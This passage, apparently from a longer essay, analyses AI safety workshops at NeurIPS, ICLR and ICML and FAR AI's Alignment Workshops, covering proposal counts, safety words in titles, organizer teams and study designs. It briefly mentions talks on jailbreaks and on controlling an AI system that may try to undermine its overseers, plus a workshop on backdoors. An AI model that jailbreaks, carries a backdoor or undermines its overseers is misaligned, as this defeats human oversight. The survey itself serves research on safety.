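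Another reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of "conversions". They said that they had relied on practitioners' beliefs, that the process was far from perfect, and that in future they would want to survey participants before and after the programmes. They added that the ranking of the programmes didn't depend heavily on conversions. By their figures, the shift in interests differed between programmes by a factor of about 2, the cost per participant by a factor of about 20, and the average weight of participants' jobs by a factor of about 7.

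The reader wasn't satisfied, because the ranking would change if a workshop converted a hundred times as many people as a social, and the claim that the two were within a factor of 2 was itself one of the practitioners' guesses. The reader accepted that a model could help an organization turn its intuitions into decisions, but thought that outsiders learned little from it beyond what those intuitions were.

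The reader was right on the question of whether the workshop changed anyone's research, because the modellers assumed that change as an input to their calculation. Their reply is a fair defence of comparing a workshop with a contest, but it does not resolve this problem. Their own disclaimers were blunter than most of the criticism. They called the analysis a starting point for discussion, described their way of estimating relevance as "not a robust method", and recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control population.

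### What a test with a comparison group would need

The first requirement is a group of people who resemble the participants but didn't take part. One possibility is authors whose papers a workshop narrowly rejected. They had similar interests and wrote for the same deadline, so a later difference between them and narrowly accepted authors would show the effect of attending, but not the effect of the call, which both groups had read. The organizers would also have to cooperate, since rejected submissions are often private, as they were at ResponsibleFM.

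Organizers could test the effect of the call itself by listing researchers in neighbouring fields and personally inviting a random half of them. Workshop chairs, who turn down many good proposals every year, could instead compare the researchers targeted by an accepted workshop with those targeted by a similar rejected one. Either comparison would control for ChatGPT's release, which affected both groups alike.

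The next step is to measure what people work on, and *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) describes a way to do this for computer science as a whole. The method labels each author each year by the subfield in which they published most, and records a migration when the label changes between one active year and the next. A version for safety would have to detect partial moves, because a professor who moves a fifth of their lab's work into safety would keep the old label. It should also treat new doctoral students separately, because those whose first paper is on safety have no earlier subject to leave.

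Researchers also change subjects without any encouragement, so any shift toward safety research should be compared with how often they normally do so. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compared the mix of topics in researchers' papers from one period to the next and found that most people in five subfields kept to fairly stable topics. This stability makes a real change of direction easier to notice, but it is also a reason to expect few such changes.

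To tell whether academics had taken up safety research or only relabelled their existing work, the people classifying the papers would have to read more than the abstracts. They could read the methods and experiments with the title, introduction and any statement about risk removed, without knowing which authors had attended the workshops, and count the papers that still looked like safety research. They would also need to follow authors for several years, and allow for those who leave a university for an AI company and may keep working on safety without publishing any of it.

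The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. Suppose that 5% of comparable researchers would turn to safety within a few years anyway, and that a workshop raises this to 6%, an increase at about the upper end of the modellers' guess. A study would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The 2022 workshop had perhaps 570 participants. Tracking the share of each person's papers that concern safety would probably reduce the number needed, but organizers would almost certainly have to pool the records of many workshops, and they would have to agree on what counts as safety before looking at the results.

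## Who organized the workshops and what their growth shows

Nobody has counted the academics whom these workshops drew into safety research, but by a rough count NeurIPS had four safety workshops in 2022 and accepted seven for 2026. The group of organizers also seems to have grown. This growth may be a sign that machine learning researchers are taking safety more seriously, or it may only reflect an increase in workshops on all subjects. If safety gained ground relative to other subjects, its share of all workshops should have increased.

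### More proposals, but not always more workshops

The table gives the figures that workshop chairs announced each year. For 2026, it includes only the valid proposals among the 477 that NeurIPS received and the 151 that ICLR received.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 131 | 60 | 46% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
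| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | – | 63 | – |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2025 | about 150 | – | – |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

NeurIPS had about three and a half times as many proposals in 2026 as in 2021. It had more than four times as many as in 2022, but that comparison exaggerates the growth because 2022 had unusually few.

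The number of accepted workshops depended mostly on space. Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues (2021) explained in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* that they couldn't live-stream more than the 60 they had chosen. NeurIPS then accepted between 56 and 63 workshops every year until 2025. It accepted fewer in 2024 than in 2022, although the chairs had almost twice as many proposals. The number rose to 102 when the conference spread its workshops over three cities. Sydney will host 48 of them.

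The number of workshops at ICLR also depends on the rooms and days available. The 2023 chairs accepted 26 workshops over two days, five of them fully online (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*). A year later, the chairs had twice as many proposals but only one day and 20 rooms in Vienna (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*). For 2025, Sui, Alquier and colleagues added a second day and doubled the number of workshops to 40 (*Workshops at ICLR 2025*), although proposals rose by only 18%.

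Proposals are a better guide to demand, but the totals count some ideas several times. Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*, expected many of the groups they had turned down to revise their proposals and try another conference. Suppose that every group keeps trying until it succeeds, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. The average number of proposals per group is then

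attempts = 1/p

If every group resubmitted its proposal until it was accepted, each would submit an average of 1.7 proposals at NeurIPS's 2022 acceptance rate and 4.5 at the 2026 rate. The number of proposals would rise by a factor of about 2.6 with no new groups. Groups often give up sooner, so this overstates the effect, but part of the increase probably comes from groups resubmitting the same proposals to one conference after another.

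### Safety words in workshop titles

NeurIPS publishes the titles of its workshops every year, so they allow a rough estimate of safety's share. The table below counts them in several ways:

- "Safety words" covers titles with "safe", "safety", "trustworthy", "responsible", "responsibly" or "alignment".
- "Wider" adds titles about security, interpretability or regulation.
- "Widest" also adds robustness, adversaries, privacy, fairness and explainability, and so covers most of what researchers call trustworthy machine learning.
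- "Agents" covers titles with "agent" or "agentic", for comparison.

| NeurIPS | Titles | Safety words | Wider | Widest | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 6 (10%) | 1 |
| 2022 | 59 | 4 (7%) | 4 (7%) | 6 (10%) | 0 |
| 2023 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) | 6 (10%) | 2 |
| 2024 | 56 | 5 (9%) | 8 (14%) | 11 (20%) | 2 |
| 2025 | 63 | 2 (3%) | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 4 |
| 2026 | 102 | 7 (7%) | 12 (12%) | 16 (16%) | 23 |

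For 2022, Sedghi and colleagues listed 60 of the 63 workshops they had accepted, and the table leaves out one that its organizers cancelled.

The sceptic is right about the safety words. They appeared in 7% of titles in 2022 and in 7% in 2026. The ups and downs in between could easily be chance. If 5% of 60 workshops are on safety in a typical year, the expected number is 3, with a standard deviation of

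√(60 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1.7

Anything from one to five would therefore be unremarkable.

Pooling the years reduces this noise. Safety words appeared in 4% of titles in 2021 and 2022, and in 5% over the following four years. The wider share rose from 4% to 10%, which is a gain in safety workshops if security, interpretability and regulation count as safety. The widest share rose from 10% to 14%.

Half of the titles that the wider count added after 2022 are on interpretability. No NeurIPS title from 2021 to 2023 contained any form of that word, but there were workshops on "explainable AI", a neighbouring subject, in 2021 and 2023, so organizers had partly changed their vocabulary. NeurIPS also had a workshop on algorithmic fairness every year from 2021 to 2024, but no title in 2025 or 2026 mentioned fairness. The widest count includes both the old words and the new ones, so it is less sensitive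 to such changes, and its increase was modest.

Counting titles can show rapid growth in a topic. Agents appeared in no titles in 2022 and in 23 in 2026, more than a fifth of the programme. Safety had no comparable rise, but some of its growth may be in workshops on agents that the count missed, such as "Who Verifies the Agents? Toward Reliable Agent Development", which contains none of the words in the wider list.

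Silva's count of main-track papers shows a much clearer increase, perhaps because a language model can classify abstracts by meaning, while a word count only finds exact words. Research can also grow within workshops that have kept the same general title for years.

#### False matches and missing workshops

Some titles match by accident. One of the seven for 2026 is "Responsible Communication of Machine Learning Research in Biomedicine", which appears to be about how scientists present their results. Another is on quantum machine learning. At ICLR in 2025, three of the 40 titles contain a safety word, including "Second Workshop on Representational Alignment", part of the series that compares brains with artificial networks, and the title of a workshop on finance. "Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications" doesn't match, because it contains "trust" rather than "trustworthy".

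The bigger problem is that the counts omit some workshops. None includes "Backdoors in Deep Learning", held at NeurIPS in 2023, although the 2022 safety workshop's scheme listed trojans among its problems. "Cooperative AI", held in 2021, is also missing from every count.

NeurIPS published descriptions with many of its 2025 workshop titles, and these show more omissions from the count. "Reliable ML from Unreliable Data" covered jailbroken chatbots and adversarial robustness, and "Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning" was about building requirements such as fairness and safety into training. The workshop on protecting language models from copying and tampering has no matching word either. Including these three would raise the wider count for 2025 from 6 to 9, or 14%, which is higher than the 2026 figure, so the year with the highest share depends on a few decisions about borderline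 cases.

Both 2025 workshops with safety words in their titles met in Mexico City, where NeurIPS held a smaller parallel meeting. NeurIPS (2025) issued a separate call for workshops there in September. Without that venue, the 2025 count would have been zero, even though the large Mechanistic Interpretability workshop met in San Diego that year.

The sceptic's case looks weaker at ICML, where seven of the 43 workshop titles listed for 2026 (16%) contain a safety word, more than twice the share at NeurIPS. One of the seven is about generating trustworthy videos, but the count also leaves out a workshop on technical AI governance because its title has no safety word. These figures would show growth only if the same count were lower for earlier ICML programmes.

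### How the chairs influence the count

Accepted workshops are a poor measure of what researchers want to discuss, because chairs choose workshops to cover a range of subjects. The ICLR 2023 chairs tried to avoid workshops with "very similar or narrow topics". The NeurIPS chairs wrote every year that they wanted a balance between research areas, and between theory and applications. If the number of good safety proposals had doubled, the chairs might have accepted only one or two more.

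ICML's figures for 2026 give some idea of how strong this effect is. At least 60 proposals, about a quarter of the total, were on "agentic AI", but only eight of the 43 published titles (19%) mention agents. If all eight came from those 60 proposals, about 13% of the proposals on agents succeeded, compared with about 19% of the others.

The same may have happened to safety. Nobody outside the conferences can check, because they publish the titles of accepted workshops but not rejected ones. A conference could settle much of the dispute by releasing the number of proposals in each subject area, without naming anyone it had rejected.

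As the number of proposals grew, each one also got fewer reviewers. In 2023, Lin and colleagues recruited 127 reviewers and obtained at least three reviews of every proposal. A year later, Salim and colleagues had 189 reviewers but could promise only two reviews for almost all proposals. For 2026, NeurIPS still guaranteed only two, although it had 353 reviewers. At ICLR, 96 people wrote 512 reviews in 2025 and 74 people wrote 417 in 2026, an average of more than five each in both years. ICML's two chairs read all the proposals themselves. When so few people judge each proposal, their individual preferences matter more, so the acceptance or rejection of a single safety workshop is weak evidence of how the field regards AI safety.

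Reviewers also can't review a proposal that lists them as an organizer or speaker. They can't later accept an invitation to speak at a workshop they reviewed, according to NeurIPS (2025). These restrictions make recruitment harder in a subject with few senior experts, because the best judges of a proposal are often the people its organizers would most like to invite.

A safety workshop's past success could help or hurt its organizers when they applied again, depending on who was chairing that year. In each year from 2021 to 2023, the NeurIPS chairs complained about proposals that relied too heavily on past success and about proposals that were too big or too broad. Both complaints would have counted against another general workshop on machine learning safety. At ICML in 2026, Neu and Paquette chose between returning and new teams case by case. Eight workshops on their list are titled as second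 or third editions, including "Agents in the Wild".

### Who the organizers were

The table lists the teams that organized eleven prominent workshops. NeurIPS lists organizers' names without their employers, so the third column describes most teams only in general terms. The last column lists people who also helped organize another workshop on safety, trustworthy machine learning or a related subject.

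| Workshop | Organizers | Where they worked | People who recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Machine Learning (ICLR 2019) | 8 | DeepMind (4), universities (4) | Weller, Krakovna, Chiappa |
| Security and Privacy of Machine Learning (ICML 2019) | 10 | Mostly universities | Li, Song, Steinhardt, Papernot, Tramèr |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems (ICLR 2021) | 7 | Mostly universities | Li, Song, Xie |
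| ML Safety (NeurIPS 2022) | 5 | Universities (2), Google and DeepMind (2), Center for AI Safety (1) | Song, Steinhardt, Krakovna, Hendrycks |
| Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (NeurIPS 2022) | 6 | Mostly universities | Li, Xiao, Anandkumar |
| SoLaR (NeurIPS 2023) | 12 | Mostly universities, some companies | Krueger, Ruis and five others |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents (NeurIPS 2024) | 6 | Mostly universities | Li, Song |
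| ResponsibleFM (NeurIPS 2025) | 18 | Mostly universities | Song, Choi, Sun |
| Mechanistic Interpretability (NeurIPS 2025) | 12 | Universities, companies and nonprofits | Yin, Lee |
| Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI (NeurIPS 2025) | 7 | Mostly universities | None |
| Agents in the Wild (ICLR 2026) | 8 | Mostly universities | Song, Chenguang Wang, Montgomery, Zhun Wang |

Most of the organizers were university researchers, so these workshops were never mainly a project of AI companies or safety nonprofits. The 2019 team was unusual because half of its members came from DeepMind.

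Dawn Song was on six of the eleven teams and Bo Li on four. The two security researchers filled only ten of the 99 places in the table, but at least one of them was on seven of the teams, over several years. Some of their recent roles may have been light. Song, for example, seems to have been an adviser at ResponsibleFM.

#### Did organizers multiply?

Teams in the table had five to ten members until 2022 and six to eighteen afterward. This fits the claim that the number of organizers grew, but some earlier teams were also large. "Security and Privacy of Machine Learning" had ten organizers in 2019, and NeurIPS lists ten, including Adrian Weller, for a privacy workshop it hosted in 2021.

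Large teams were also common in other subjects. The 63 workshops at NeurIPS 2025 averaged about eight organizers, and 21 had more than eight. A workshop on training environments for agents had eighteen, as many as ResponsibleFM. The six workshops in that year's wider safety count averaged 10.5 organizers, or nine without ResponsibleFM, so safety teams were perhaps a little larger than the rest.

There is better evidence that the circle of organizers widened. Bo Li helped organize most of the early workshops on security, trust and social responsibility, whereas the six safety workshops at NeurIPS 2025 had 63 organizers, none of whom worked on more than one. Only a few of them, including Song, Yejin Choi, Laura Ruis and Kayo Yin, had organized an earlier workshop on safety or social responsibility. Some of this is due to specialization, because an expert on pathogens has little reason to help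 run a workshop on regulation. The new organizers were also not necessarily new to their subjects, since fields such as mechanistic interpretability existed before they had workshops.

The chairs' criteria gave proposers a reason to list more organizers. In 2024, ICLR's chairs wanted organizers and speakers to be diverse in geography, gender, institution and seniority, which is much easier for a team of ten than for a team of four. In 2025, they gave particular attention to teams that linked the Americas, Europe and Africa with research centres in the Asia-Pacific region, where the conference was meeting. Adding an organizer has almost no downside for a proposal, may help it, and gives the person a line on a CV. The number of listed organizers may therefore have grown faster than the number of people doing the work.

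#### The 2026 limits

To protect the quality of workshops, NeurIPS introduced limits for 2026 of eight organizers per proposal and two proposals per person. The chairs found only five violations.

The first limit would have ruled out a third of the 2025 NeurIPS workshops in their existing form. SoLaR in 2023 and Mechanistic Interpretability in 2025 each had twelve organizers and would have had to drop four. ResponsibleFM would have had to drop ten, or reclassify more of its organizers as advisers. Smaller safety teams at NeurIPS from 2026 on therefore won't mean that interest has declined. The total number of organizers could still rise, because twelve workshops with up to eight organizers each would have room for 96 people.

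The two-proposal limit mainly affects well-known researchers, whose names may make a proposal look stronger. In 2025 Song, Anima Anandkumar and Yoshua Bengio each helped organize two of the workshops that NeurIPS accepted. They may have been on other proposals that failed. If a person is on n proposals, and each has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

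1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 2026 acceptance rate, the chance of having at least one proposal accepted is about 40% with two proposals and 72% with five. Before the limit, a researcher who wanted to be fairly sure of organizing a workshop could join several teams. Now they have to choose, which leaves more places for other people. The limit also makes it harder for one person to connect many subjects, as Li and Song once did.

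### Socials and the Alignment Workshops

Workshop counts leave out the other gatherings that safety researchers hold alongside the conferences. The simplest are socials, which don't need papers, reviewers or a day of talks. NeurIPS issues a separate call for them. In 2022, David Krueger and two others organized the NeurIPS safety social, which cost far less per person than the safety workshop. Krueger helped start SoLaR a year later. But socials produce no papers and give academics little to show their departments.

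FAR AI's Alignment Workshops are much more ambitious. The nonprofit has held them in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and London, among other places, and it often chooses a city where one of the three conferences is about to meet. The San Diego edition took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before the main part of NeurIPS. The Seoul edition, listed in FAR AI's *Events*, was on 6 July 2026, the day before ICML's main sessions began. In each case, people could attend the workshop and the conference on one trip. Because FAR AI organizes the workshops separately from the conferences, it can also add an edition without competing for a room.

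The San Diego talks covered almost the whole field. FAR AI's page *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists 31 talks besides the opening remarks. Santosh Vempala spoke on why language models make things up, Xander Davies on jailbreaks, Bryce Cai on testing what AI can do in biology, Max Tegmark on provably safe AI and Divya Siddarth on democracy. Others discussed privacy, computer security, interpretability, and how to control an AI system that may be trying to undermine its overseers. The event was therefore the nearest thing to a general safety workshop that year, but it was outside the official NeurIPS programme.

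The two kinds of event share many people. The speakers included Song, Li, Samuel Bowman of the first SoLaR, Alex Beutel of "Next Generation of AI Safety" and Chirag Agarwal, an organizer of "Regulatable ML". Daniel Kang, who had won the student prize at ICLR's 2019 debugging workshop, argued that benchmarks for AI agents are broken. Researchers known for security and reliability therefore spoke at an event whose declared subject was alignment, a kind of movement between communities that can't be seen from workshop titles.

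#### Open calls and invitations

At most official workshops, anyone can submit a paper. The ResponsibleFM organizers hid authors' names from reviewers, so in principle an unknown student had the same chance as a professor. People apply to attend or speak at an Alignment Workshop through an expression-of-interest form, and FAR AI knows who the applicants are when it decides whom to include. Its page describes the participants as "top machine learning researchers and practitioners" from industry, academia and government.

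Choosing the participants lets a small group of experts skip basic definitions, and people may talk more freely about unfinished or sensitive work when they know who is in the room. FAR AI also set aside time for breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations.

The programme committees also work under different rules. NeurIPS bans talks by organizers, which stops them from using a workshop to promote themselves. At the San Diego event, three of the five committee members gave talks, and a fourth, Adam Gleave of FAR AI, made the opening remarks. The committee included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, so no single institution controlled it, but nobody outside the event had to approve the programme.

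Official workshops choose speakers less openly than their calls for papers suggest. Organizers invite the main speakers privately, often before they submit the proposal, and an unknown author can usually hope for a poster and sometimes a short talk. The difference between submitting an anonymous paper and filling in an expression-of-interest form is greatest for people early in their careers. A doctoral student with one good result and no contacts can get into a workshop with an anonymous paper, but has little to put on the form.

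An invitation can also reach people whom an open call wouldn't. A senior professor with doubts about AI safety is unlikely to write a four-page paper for a safety workshop, but might accept a personal invitation to spend two days debating the subject with Bengio. A workshop inside the conference is easier for an academic who is merely curious, because they are already there.

Neel Nanda took part in both kinds of event within a week. He gave a talk called "Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability" at the Alignment Workshop in San Diego. On 7 December he helped run the Mechanistic Interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, where he could not repeat the talk because of the ban on talks by organizers.
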